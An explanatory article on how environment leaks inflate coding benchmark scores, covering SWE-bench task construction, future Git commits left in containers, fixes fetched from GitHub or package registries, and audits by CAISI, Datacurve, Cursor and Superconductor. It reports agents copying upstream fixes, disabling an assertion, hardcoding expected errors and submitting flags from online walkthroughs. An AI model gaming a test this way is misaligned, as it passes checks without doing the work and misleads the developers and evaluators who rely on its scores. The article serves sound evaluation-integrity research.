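# Environment leaks that inflate coding and mathematics benchmark scores

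## How a coding benchmark task is built and where its answer can leak

An environment leak is any route by which an AI agent can reach the answer to a benchmark task while working on it. An agent is a language model that works over many steps by calling tools such as a command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and other people rely on them to judge how much work an agent can do unaided. An agent that finds the known answer during the run and submits it raises its score without solving the task.

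Evaluators can measure how much leaks inflate a benchmark score by running the benchmark twice, once with the leaks available (an open run) and once with them closed (a sealed run). The inflation is the open score minus the sealed score, in percentage points. Mathematics questions with published answers can leak too, but it is easiest to see how leaks work in coding benchmarks, because most of the well-known ones reuse old bugs whose fixes anyone can download.

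### From a merged fix to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that many later coding benchmarks follow. The method starts from how open-source software is repaired. A project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and a record of every change. Each recorded change is called a commit. Users report bugs as "issues", usually on the hosting site GitHub. A developer proposes a fix as a "pull request", which the maintainers merge into the code if they accept it.

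Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests (programs that check whether the code behaves correctly). Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

One pull request supplies nearly all the parts of a coding benchmark task. A script splits its changes by file path. Changes to test files become the hidden tests, and all other changes become the reference solution, also called the gold patch. The issue text becomes the task description. The task starts from the base commit, the state of the code just before the real fix.

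The agent then works in a container, an isolated file system with the software it needs to run the project. A harness, which is ordinary software around the model, delivers the task, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) say the agent is supposed to have only the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. The benchmark withholds the reference solution and the tests.

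When the agent finishes, its edits leave the container as a patch, a text file of added and removed lines. The grader takes a clean copy of the base commit, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass (typically one in a SWE-bench task), and those that already passed must still pass (typically 51). Grading on a clean copy guards against tampering with the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found agents rewriting test files during their runs, which gained them nothing because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

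Leaks in the repository began to matter once models got a shell. In 2023 there was little reason to worry about them. Jimenez and colleagues pasted the issue and some retrieved files into the model's prompt and asked for a patch. The model had no command line to search the rest of the repository, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The benchmarks that come up most often are these:

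- SWE-bench is the original set of 2,294 Python tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.
- SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages other than Python, which Kabir collected by the SWE-bench method.
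- SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, report that the average reference solution runs to 107 lines across four files.
- Terminal-Bench is the odd one out, with hand-written jobs such as compiling a program or configuring a system. In version 2.0 there were 89, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each: an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution.

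### One bug and the copies of its fix

This example uses an imaginary Python library for date arithmetic. In March 2021 a user opens an issue reporting that the function that counts the days between two dates returns one day too few whenever the range includes 29 February. A week later a maintainer changes three lines, adds a test that expects 366 days for the whole of 2020, and merges both in one pull request. The fix ships in version 2.5 in April. Years later a benchmark builder finds the pull request, restores the code to the commit before it, and gives an agent the issue.

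By then those three lines, or enough information to rebuild them, may sit in any of the following places.

- The repository's later history. Git, the program that records the changes, stores commits as permanent objects and finds them through named pointers such as branches and tags. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that going back to an older commit, or deleting a branch, only moves or removes pointers. The later commits stay on disk until a clean-up deletes them. So a builder who clones the whole project and steps back to March 2021 has packed the fix into the container as a future commit, and users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025, as CAISI recounts, that agents were finding such commits.
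- The hosting site. The merged pull request, the discussion under it and the current version of the file are all on GitHub, one download command away if the container has a network connection.
- Newer releases of the package. Python's installer, `pip`, will fetch version 2.5 on request, source code included. Blocking it is awkward, because many tasks need `pip` to install other things. CAISI had left the internet on for that reason when it caught an agent looking up newer code.
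- Copies already installed. Some other program in the container may depend on the date library and have brought version 2.5 along with it. Gui also lists package caches, temporary directories and second checkouts of the same project. None of these needs a network.
- Test files. The hidden test contains the number 366 and the exact call that must produce it. SWE-bench adds its tests only at grading time, but a builder who copies a whole task folder into the container puts the tests within reach, and possibly the reference solution, which in Terminal-Bench sits in the same folder.
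- The task text. The user who reported the bug may have worked out the cause and pasted a suggested fix into the issue.
- Copies of the benchmark itself. Each SWE-bench record has one field for the reference patch and another for the hidden tests, and the whole file is a public download. An agent that recognises the task can look up its row.

Whether the task text can leak the answer is disputed. Jimenez and colleagues dropped every comment written after work on the fix had begun, but they kept fixes suggested in the original report. Brand and Denain note that an earlier analysis by Aleithan and colleagues called this a "solution leak", but reject the label because real bug reports often propose a fix and many projects ask for one. Their objection seems right, since the agent was meant to read the issue and a maintainer would have read the same words. A suggested fix makes the task easier,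 which matters when interpreting a score, but the agent has not bypassed any restriction to get it.

CAISI also judges by what the evaluator intended to measure, not by whether the agent broke a written rule or the model understood that a shortcut was unwelcome. An agent that lists the project's full history may not have disobeyed any instruction, but if the evaluator wanted to measure bug-fixing and the agent passed by reading the fix, the measurement is wrong.

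### Leaked, memorised and gamed answers

People in this field use "contamination" for two different faults, and often group a third with them. The leap-year bug shows the differences fairly clearly.

If the agent finds the April 2021 commit during the run and copies its three lines, it has retrieved a known answer through an environment leak instead of deriving it. CAISI calls this solution contamination.

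Now suppose the container holds no trace of the fix, but the model's training data included version 2.5 of the library, and the model writes the three lines from memory. This is training contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives good evidence that it happens. In its experiment, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task trying to draw benchmark details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the reference fix, or verbatim details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini produced the description and the patch when given only a task's identification number. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a related effect in 2023 and found that most models did about equally well on older and newer tasks. They took that as a promising sign that models would not solve tasks by remembering later versions of the code.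 This was a fair reading for the models of that year, but it has not held up.

An agent that never gets hold of the fix could still pass the test, without repairing the function, by adding a line that returns 366 whenever the start date is 1 January 2020. This is grader gaming, in which the scoring program reports success for work that does not do the task. CAISI found a real case involving an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made the assertion fail, but it passed by disabling the assertion and leaving the bug in place.

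The faults need different remedies. Better tests catch gamed code because it is wrong, but they can't catch a copied fix that is correct. Deleting future commits doesn't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training. Using tasks newer than the training data prevents this, at least until the next model is trained, but CAISI notes explicitly that even these tasks can leak their answers.

SWE-Bench Pro was designed to guard against training contamination, but not against leaks from the container. Deng and colleagues chose repositories under copyleft licences, which discourage companies from training commercial models on the code, and bought private code from start-ups. They called the result contamination-resistant by design. The plan was sensible, and OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified. However, *Dissecting model behavior through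 agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers can still hold reachable future commits.

Researchers disagree about whether recalling a fix from training counts as a shortcut. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts code rebuilt from training memory as one, along with code fetched from the web or local history. Gui counts recall as honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. Whether or not recall is honest, it is more useful to count it separately when interpreting a score, because an evaluator can seal a container but cannot remove what the model has memorized. In practice, recall can also lead to an attempt to fetch the answer. In one of Gui's runs, a model working on the video software FFmpeg recalled that the project had already fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. The network was off, and the model eventually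 worked out the answer.

### What the final patch cannot reveal

A SWE-bench-style grader receives only the patch from the run. If one agent writes the three leap-year lines after an hour of debugging and another copies them from the merged pull request, both submit the same patch and pass the same tests. More careful grading can't reveal the copying, because the grader's input doesn't include how each agent produced the patch. Ludwig and colleagues give this as the reason such shortcuts so often go unnoticed.

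Stricter tests can increase the advantage of a leaked answer. The reference solution always passes the hidden tests, because the builder discarded any task where it didn't, so a faithful copy passes too, however strict the tests are. A solution written without the leak can fail even if it is correct. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found that in 35.5% of them the tests enforced particular implementation details. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug correctly still fails unless it uses that name, which it would know if it had seen the real fix. OpenAI was concerned about models that had seen the fix in training, but an agent that looks it up during the task gains the same advantage.

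Comparing the submitted patch with the reference doesn't reliably reveal copying either. Brand and Denain report that the quickest fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators estimated would take under 15 minutes, change five lines on average, and two competent programmers could easily write the same five lines. An agent can also rename the variables in a patch it copied. The transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, does distinguish copied patches from independent ones, because the command that printed the fix will normally appear there.

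### Why solved problems are exposed

The filters that make a pull request usable as a task also guarantee that its answer is already available. Jimenez and colleagues needed merged fixes, which are in the project's history and normally in later releases. They wanted well-maintained projects, so they drew on the most downloaded Python packages, which are widely copied. Using private code keeps the answer off public websites but doesn't fully solve the problem, because every SWE-Bench Pro task, including those from start-ups, starts from two consecutive commits, and the later one contains the answer. By contrast, a programmer working on a new bug has no existing fix to find.

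The alternative is to write tasks whose answers do not already exist. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks, and *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that their reference solutions are newly written and were never merged into the public projects. Ludwig and colleagues ran three open models on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual with network access and ordinary instructions, and had a panel of language models judge the transcripts. Agents searched for answers in more than half the runs on both benchmarks. Depending on the model, they found answers in 43.8% to 79.2% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual but only 6.2% to 17.4% on DeepSWE, most likely because there was much less to find.

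Even a newly written task can leak, because anyone who solves it can post the solution. Terminal-Bench's tasks are hand-written, but version 4.0 dropped two of them because their solutions were public.

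## Future commits left in the repository history

The repository's own history is the easiest place for an agent to find a leftover fix, because reading it requires only Git and no network connection. SWE-bench's build scripts reset each project to its base commit and removed its link to GitHub. The files in the container matched their state before the fix, but the later commits were still on disk, and one ordinary Git command listed most of them.

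### How Git stores commits

Git stores a project as a collection of objects and names each one by a hash, a long string computed from the object's content. Gui describes the three types that matter here. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory and maps names to blobs or other trees. A commit points to one tree, a snapshot of the whole project, and records an author, a message and the hashes of its parents (the commits it was built on).

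Git stores each commit as a full snapshot. The `git show` command compares a commit's snapshot with its parent's and prints the lines that differ. If the commit fixed the bug, the output is the reference solution, often with the new tests.

A commit records its parents but not its children, so following these parent links from an old commit leads only to earlier ones. Following them from a newer commit back to the old one passes through every commit in between.

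A Git reference is a named pointer to a commit. A branch is a reference that moves forward as developers add commits. A tag normally stays on one commit, and most projects use tags to mark releases. A remote-tracking branch records which commit a branch on the server pointed to when the local copy last contacted the server. Git also keeps a reflog, a local list of the commits each reference used to point to, so that people can undo mistakes.

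A Git object is reachable if Git can get to it by following links from a reference. Moving a branch or deleting a tag can make commits unreachable, but only a clean-up called garbage collection deletes them. Gui explains that, by default, garbage collection keeps unreachable objects younger than a grace period and treats anything the reflog still lists as reachable. These defaults help developers recover work they discarded by accident, but they also mean that a project's future commits can remain in the repository after someone tries to remove them.

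### A worked example with five commits and one tag

Suppose the imaginary date library with the leap-year bug has just five commits, in this order:

- A adds the function that counts days.
- B is the last commit before the fix, and so the base commit.
- C is the fix, with its test.
- D prepares release 2.5, and the maintainer gives it the tag `v2.5`.
- E corrects a spelling mistake in the manual and is the newest commit on the main branch.

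A benchmark builder wants a container with the project at B. `git log --all` lists every commit reachable from any branch, any tag or the current position. The table shows what the command lists at each stage of the builder's work.

| What the builder does | References afterwards | What `git log --all` lists | Where the fix is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the project from GitHub | Main branch and remote-tracking branch at E, tag at D | E, D, C, B, A | In the listing |
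| 2. Rewinds the main branch to B | Main branch at B, remote-tracking branch at E, tag at D | E, D, C, B, A | In the listing |
| 3. Removes the link to GitHub | Main branch at B, tag at D | D, C, B, A | In the listing, because the tag leads to it |
| 4. Deletes the tag | Main branch at B | B, A | On disk; the reflog still lists E, which leads back to C |
| 5. Erases the reflog and Git's note of where the branch stood before the rewind | Main branch at B | B, A | On disk until a clean-up removes it |

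After step 2, the builder could easily believe the later commits were gone, because the working files match B and `git log` without `--all` lists only B and A. Removing the link in step 3 also deletes the remote-tracking branch, and with it the route to E. But the tag at D is stored locally, so it remains and keeps D and its parent, C, reachable. `git log --all` therefore still lists the fix, and `git show` prints it.

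Step 4 is only a partial fix, because an agent can still read E's hash from the reflog and walk back two commits. After step 5, the commits still exist, but the agent has to search Git's raw storage for objects that nothing points to, which takes more specialised knowledge.

SWE-bench stopped at step 3. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark evaluations, published the build script for one task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The script copies all of Django from GitHub, rewinds it to the base commit, removes the link to GitHub and installs the package. The resulting container layer took up 330 megabytes, of which 291 were history. That history covers far more than one task, because the fixes for all 850 of SWE-bench's Django tasks are in the same project.

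The fix was harder to hide in the real repositories than in the five-commit one, because a widely used package has many release tags. Deleting one tag would have achieved little, since the fix stayed in the listing as long as any tag later than the fix remained on the same line of development.

LogicStar met the same problem when it repackaged the SWE-bench containers to save disk space. The simplest design was to copy each project's newest state once and then go back to the commit each task needed. LogicStar rejected it because it would have left future commits in the history, and agents had already exploited such commits.

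### From a warning to issue 465

Epoch AI published the script in July 2025, in a post about making the containers smaller. The engineer who wrote it left the history in place so that the new containers would be identical to those the official scripts produced, but questioned in a side note whether it should be there at all. The engineer argued that a model should see the past history, since a human developer would have it, but nothing from after the merge. According to the note, a model might see later changes by switching to a later version tag or by recovering commits that no reference pointed to. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but might become one later.

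In September 2025 Jacob Kahn opened issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page to report that agents could look at the future state of a repository during SWE-bench Verified runs. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a task from pytest, a tool for testing Python code, in a container that held pytest 5.2.4. The agent ran `git log --all`, found later commits and concluded that the problem was "a real bug that was already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest". It wrote that it needed to apply the same fix.

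That model's version name includes the date May 2025, so an agent capable of this was already in use when Epoch AI's engineer judged it to be a future risk. The engineer had identified the mechanism correctly, but by July nobody had searched the transcripts for it.

Members of the SWE-bench team responded publicly. One called the leak a classic bug and said the team had wrongly believed that its code was enough to hide the later history. As the worked example shows, removing the link to GitHub does hide something, so the mistake is easy to understand. The team also said that it had read many transcripts over the years and had seen the behaviour only in recent models, possibly because their training rewarded passing tests by any means.

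It was harder to tell how many runs the leak had affected. One team member wrote that it had affected a tiny fraction of agents, in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that the overall trends still held. The GitHub comment cited in support described only a quick preliminary search, and its writer had no automatic method for checking the existing transcripts, so the estimate was an informed impression rather than a count.

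Later evidence from SWE-Bench Pro suggests that the impression was roughly right for 2025 models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* counted how often an agent ran `git show` on the exact commit containing the fix and then passed the task. Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in Kahn's example, did so on 0.00% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 0.90%. The same developer's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached 4.32% and 4.67%. The tasks and harness were different, and the count leaves out agents that saw the fix in some other way (the pytest agent's `git log --all` would not qualify by itself). Still, the results are consistent with the team's remark that the behaviour had arrived with recent models. They also show that the small effect in September 2025 did not predict the size of the effect a year later.

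Two pull requests, numbers 471 and 533, fixed the leak, and the team released new containers in which the agent could no longer reach the relevant commits. The team also began work on a website where people could browse the transcripts instead of downloading them from cloud storage, in the hope that more readers would catch the next problem sooner. Evaluators who build their own containers need their own fix. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it deletes all history after each task's original issue when a container starts.

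Some onlookers asked why the benchmark left any history in the container. The usual answer, which Epoch AI's engineer had already given, is that old commits show why the code looks the way it does, and consulting them is part of the job the benchmark is supposed to measure. Deleting the entire history removes the leak but also some legitimate evidence. Deleting only the future commits is harder, because Git stores them in the same place and form as the past ones.

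### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, released in the same year as issue 465 with tasks from different repositories, had the same fault in its containers. A user reported it in 2025 as issue 7 on the benchmark's GitHub page. The fault was still there in 2026, when issue 93 recorded that Poolside, which develops coding models, had independently reproduced the leak.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a non-profit unrelated to the government's CAISI), explains that the original setup rewound the repository to the base commit but left the full history exposed, including later commits, as in step 2 of the worked example. According to *Dissecting model behavior*, the branches, tags or reflogs that lead to those commits can also survive, so in some of these containers an agent can reach them even without a forgotten tag.

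In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, because models had seen too many of its answers in training, and pointed developers to SWE-Bench Pro. This was a reasonable response to training contamination, but it moved attention to a benchmark whose public containers still leaked future commits, at a time when the newest models had started to read repository history much more often than their predecessors. That leak had already been fixed in SWE-bench Verified, so the older benchmark was safer in this respect.

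CAIS runs SWE-Bench Pro through Harbor, an open framework for agent evaluations. When it found agents taking fixes from the repository history, it changed its own version of the dataset so that agents see only a single starting commit. It warned that the official Harbor containers might still be unpatched. Two organisations can therefore report SWE-Bench Pro scores for the same model when only one of them used containers with the fixes in the history. To compare the scores, readers need to know which containers each organisation used.

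### What Datacurve counted

The leak became widely known through Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to AI developers and makes the DeepSWE benchmark. To compare DeepSWE with SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve had a language model read transcripts from both and classify how each run had ended. One label, "CHEATED", marked runs in which the agent passed by reading the answer instead of solving the problem, according to VentureBeat. Typically, the agent ran `git log --all`, or `git show` with a commit hash, and pasted the merged patch into its submission.

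Datacurve gave two sets of figures, and later accounts have often mixed them up.

For both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Datacurve reviewed received the label. The figure was around 1% for Google's Gemini models, and Datacurve found no case among OpenAI's GPT models.

The second is the share of passing runs in which the model copied the fix, which was about 18% for Opus 4.7 and about 25% for Opus 4.6. Secondary reports often repeat these percentages. The 25% figure does not mean that Opus 4.6 copied the fix on a quarter of the tasks or that its score was 25 points too high.

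The two sets fit together. If $c$ is the share of all runs that an agent passed by copying and $p$ is the share it passed by any means, then the share of passes that were copied is

$$s = \frac{c}{p}.$$

Anthropic's published SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus 4.6 was 53.4%. A quarter of that is 13.4% of all runs, which agrees well with "more than 12%". The formula also explains why the two models differ in $s$ but are close in $c$. With $c$ at about 12% for both, an $s$ of 18% implies that Opus 4.7 passed around two-thirds of the reviewed runs, and an $s$ of 25% implies that Opus 4.6 passed around half. The newer model copied about as often as the older one, but copied passes were a smaller share of its total because it passed more runs without copying.

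A summary of a Datacurve talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), describes the 25% and 18% figures as attempts to recover the fix from the history, not rates of success. According to the summary, the talk gave no exact denominators. Datacurve's written account instead describes the figures as shares of passes, which is the better reading because the arithmetic above supports it.

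Neither figure measures inflation, because an agent that copied a fix might have solved the task anyway. *Dissecting model behavior* ran Opus 4.6 with and without the future commits, and removing them lowered the score by about 7 points, well below 12. The comparison is loose because the harness and the selection of runs were different, but it suggests that a fair number of the copied passes were on tasks the model could have solved without copying.

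The audit was also small. Datacurve annotated roughly 90 runs per model, and if that number holds for the SWE-Bench Pro part, 12% is about eleven runs. A few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably, so a difference of one or two points between models is too small to interpret.

The contrast between developers is more doubtful. VentureBeat wrote that most models ignore the solution in the history and Claude does not. *Dissecting model behavior* covered many more runs, with five attempts at every public task, and found that GPT-5.4 was the model that most often opened the exact fix and then passed, at 5.33% of tasks. Chance does not easily explain the disagreement, since at that rate, treating the runs as independent, a reviewer who read 90 of them would have less than a 1% chance of finding no cases. Differences in the harness, the prompt or the GPT models each group ran seem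 a likelier cause. Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model from Alibaba, was more exposed than any of them, with an estimated 18 points of its score due to leaked history under ordinary instructions.

So models from more than one company show this behaviour, but its frequency varies a great deal, even between models from the same company. Opus 4.5 opened the exact fix and passed in only 0.65% of tasks, about a seventh of Opus 4.6's share.

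Datacurve later had to retract some of its own scores after its testers exposed the answers to a model in the same way, according to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*.

### How ordinary browsing reaches the fix

An agent can come across the fix in the repository history while working as a careful programmer would. Some transcripts, though, look as if the agent knew it was being tested and went looking for the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that 9% of the transcripts it examined from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting contained a search of the history for the fix.

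Programmers who find a bug in an unfamiliar file often check the repository history to see when somebody last changed the faulty function, and why. Adding `--all` extends the search to other branches, which makes sense in a project where people work on several versions at once. Someone who maintains an old release has good reason to check whether a newer branch has already fixed the bug. Gui similarly points out that developers often write a patch on one branch and merge it back into an older one, so a repository can contain newer commits for legitimate reasons.

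In a leaky container, this routine leads the agent to the fix. Git lists the newest commits first. In the date library, an agent that requests the history of the file containing the day-counting function, across all branches and tags, sees the fix at the top of the list. The commit message might read "Count 29 February when the range includes it", which would give the agent the cause of the bug before it opens the commit. Agents usually limit the listing to the file or function named in the bug report, and the fix is the commit most likely to match. Filtering makes the fix easier to find in a project as large as Django, where an unfiltered listing would put years of later commits above it.

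Commits other than the exact fix can also reveal the answer. *Dissecting model behavior* lists several, including merge commits, release commits, copies of the same change on another branch, and follow-up commits that show what the fix was meant to guarantee. The paper's count of agents that ran `git show` on the exact fix is therefore only a lower bound on how many saw the answer.

In an experiment that bears directly on intent, the same work gave four Qwen models extra instructions. Before editing any file, they were to read its history and check who last changed each line, and to search all branches for every function or other symbol named in the task. The instructions did not mention a fix or later commits, and would pass for good advice in a handbook for new engineers. With them, the part of the score attributable to leaked history rose for all four models, and for Qwen3.5 27B it rose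 from 0.01 points to 11.79. That model found the leak regularly when given the instructions, though it had seldom or never used it without them.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this cheating. Datacurve's label covers any pass obtained by reading the answer, whatever led the agent there. Gui counts routine use of `git log --all` as honest work even when it brings up future commits, because the command is a standard tool and the agent was not looking for those commits. Under Gui's definition, an agent cheats when it seeks out commits later than the base commit in order to find the upstream fix.

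This distinction is sensible, but it can be hard to apply to an actual transcript. In the pytest run, the agent listed the history as a routine step, recognised that the fix came from a later version than the one it was working on, and used it. It may not have set out to find the answer, but by the time it wrote the patch it was clearly no longer working the bug out for itself. A count based on what the agent submitted would include this run, but one based on what it was looking for might not.

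An innocent explanation is much less plausible when the agent bypasses branches and tags and searches Git's raw storage for commits that nothing points to, as it would have to after step 5 of the worked example. Gui rates this as a more severe form of the behaviour because engineers normally have no reason to search there, and doing so takes specialised knowledge.

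## Fixes retrieved from the public web during a run

Deleting future commits from a container doesn't remove the copies on other computers, so an agent with a network connection can still download the fix.

### Why the network is on

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents in its evaluations used the internet mostly to install packages. A benchmark builder can install packages in advance, but it is hard to include everything the tasks need. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised edition of SWE-Bench Pro in which 32 tasks still download something during grading. Its harness therefore opens the network while it prepares the container and again while it runs the tests. Between those two steps, the agent can contact only the model.

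Agents can also have good reasons to read the web. Some bug reports contain links or screenshots that a developer would open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this but still switches off web retrieval, judging the risk of leaks to be worse than the lost context. On cybersecurity tasks, CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, and considered both legitimate.

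SWE-bench leaves the decision about network access to whoever supplies the agent software, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), and none of the benchmarks in that survey enforced isolation at the network level. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. The benchmark's documentation gave no preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. It now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

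A model can sometimes retrieve a benchmark's fixes from the web in one laboratory but not in another. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that this kind of leak depends on the particular run, and that a benchmark's makers can't certify for an evaluator that a run is free of it.

### Routes from the bug report to the fix

Suppose the leap-year bug is run in a container with a clean Git history and an open internet connection. The agent can use the issue text and the project's name to find the project's GitHub page.

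An agent can retrieve a fix most directly from its merged pull request. GitHub serves the changed lines of any public pull request as plain text, so an agent with only a command line can fetch them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, includes a transcript in which an agent working on a Cloudflare project named pull request 2388 as the fix and requested its changes. File names alone can also help, because finding the right files is a good part of the work in a large project. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that asked GitHub which files a fix to the database Apache Druid had changed and printed only their names, though the response also contained the changed lines.

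An agent can download the current version of the file instead of the pull request. For the date library, it would compare the current day-counting function with the old one and see that three lines differ. This is harder in an active project, where the agent might also have to work around years of unrelated edits.

Blocking GitHub achieves little if the agent can still install a release that contains the fix from a package registry, the server from which `pip` and similar tools download software. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark about replacing vulnerable dependencies, blocks GitHub and three services that provide copies of GitHub files, but keeps the registries open. This is reasonable for that benchmark because installing newer packages is part of the task. On a SWE-bench task, the same setting would leave the fix available for any project that publishes its releases to a registry.

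Finally, the agent can search for the benchmark instead of the project. Jain reports that one agent found a copy of SWE-bench on a web page that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another agent obtained the hidden test files and used them to game the grader by hardcoding the exact error message the tests required. Answer keys for question sets also leak through web pages.

Search engines make these pages fairly easy to find. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran 40 queries about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks through one search service on a single day in August 2026. For 35 of the queries, the top ten results included a page connected with the task. The answer was directly reachable from the results of 7 queries and partly reachable from 23. The test involved no agents, so it did not measure how often they use these answers.

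Cutting off the container's network doesn't necessarily stop an agent from searching the web, because some agent products run their web search tool outside the container. Dan and colleagues had to disable those tools separately.

Retrieving a fix helps a model much more than finding information about it. The Qwen Team reviewed training runs by one of its models, which passed 60.0% of the time overall. The pass rate was 61.7% for runs in which the model looked up outside information about the fix and 72.3% for runs in which it retrieved an actual solution, such as a patch. These are correlations, and the model may have searched more on some kinds of task than others, but the difference is in the expected direction.

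### What CAISI found in its 2025 logs

In late 2025 CAISI searched its past evaluation transcripts for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman published the results. There were too many transcripts to read by hand, so three language models read each one, along with a list of known shortcuts, the task's score and its intended solution (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which a shortcut appeared to have produced a pass. CAISI warned that the tool could still miss cases, and gave its percentages as lower bounds.

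CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code. In one transcript, it wrote that it would download the change from GitHub for "a lesson", then fetched the latest version of the function it was meant to repair. CAISI found no such passes by GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Two such passes in roughly 2,500 runs is consistent with the 0.1% that Hamin and Edelman give for the benchmark.

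CAISI also looked for agents that had read future commits in the local history, since other users had just reported that leak. Opus 4 had viewed some, but never the reference fix for the bug it was working on. In one run it searched the history for a string of digits from the issue's tests and found a later commit that changed those tests. That commit could have helped it, but CAISI did not count this as finding the solution.

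Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges from past competitions, had a similar weakness. To pass, an agent must break into a program or examine some files and submit the secret string hidden there, called a flag. Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards, and some include the flag. GPT-5 used online answers to solve challenges three times and o3 did so once, together making up 0.3% of the Cybench logs. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the letters that the flags begin with, and submitted the match. CAISI's instructions had not forbidden this. The models had different numbers of attempts, so these counts are weak evidence of which was more likely to search for answers.

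Attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess a flag, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 also tried to make the tests load a newer installed copy of the package instead of the code it was supposed to fix, but this never worked. Most of these attempts did not involve looking up answers, so they suggest that the models of 2025 would try shortcuts but are not evidence that many web searches narrowly failed.

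### Higher rates in 2026

CAISI's counts cover models and settings from 2025, and audits of newer models have found far higher rates. Cursor's auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had found the merged pull request or the fixed file on the web in 57% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs. Dan and colleagues mention a model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed.

When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5 on their revised benchmark, 32 of 642 runs (5%) contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. The 5% rate is many times CAISI's but less than a tenth of Cursor's. Cursor's count isn't equivalent, though, because it included the whole public web. The prompts may matter too, since Jain found that attempts increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. Opus 5 may also be less inclined to look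 things up, but the two audits differ in set-up, so their results don't establish this.

Agents can also retrieve solutions to tasks other than bug fixes. *GameLogicBench* (2026) includes 20 tasks built from open-source games and game components. In one, the builders removed the working code from a character's movement component and asked the agent to rebuild it. The brief names the original project and the file that contains its notes, which gives an agent with internet access specific terms to search for. In a test with the network open, four of the five combinations of model and agent software retrieved original source code, and all four scored higher than they did with the network closed. The closed-network runs also included an instruction to work only from local files, though an agent without a connection had little alternative.

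### Superconductor's audit of its own pull requests

Superconductor sells a shared workspace for programmers and coding agents, and it builds benchmarks from customers' code. It also runs a benchmark on its own product, using ten pull requests that its engineers considered good work. Agents receive a specification written from each pull request and must build the feature themselves.

Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, says Superconductor began its audit after a submission from Cursor's model Composer 2.5 looked too much like the original change. The transcript showed that the agent had searched the pull requests, fetched the main branch from the server, found the commit and applied it to its own copy. Superconductor then audited 339 runs. All of them used Git, and 49, or about 14%, had retrieved the original change. The agent reused the code directly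 in 32 of these, and in the other 17 it read the original and relied on it without copying.

| Model | Runs that retrieved the change | Of these, runs that used GitHub's tools or search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6, all versions | 16 | 0 |
| Composer 2.5, including Fast | 7 | 2 |
| Cursor's "Auto" setting | 3 | 0 |
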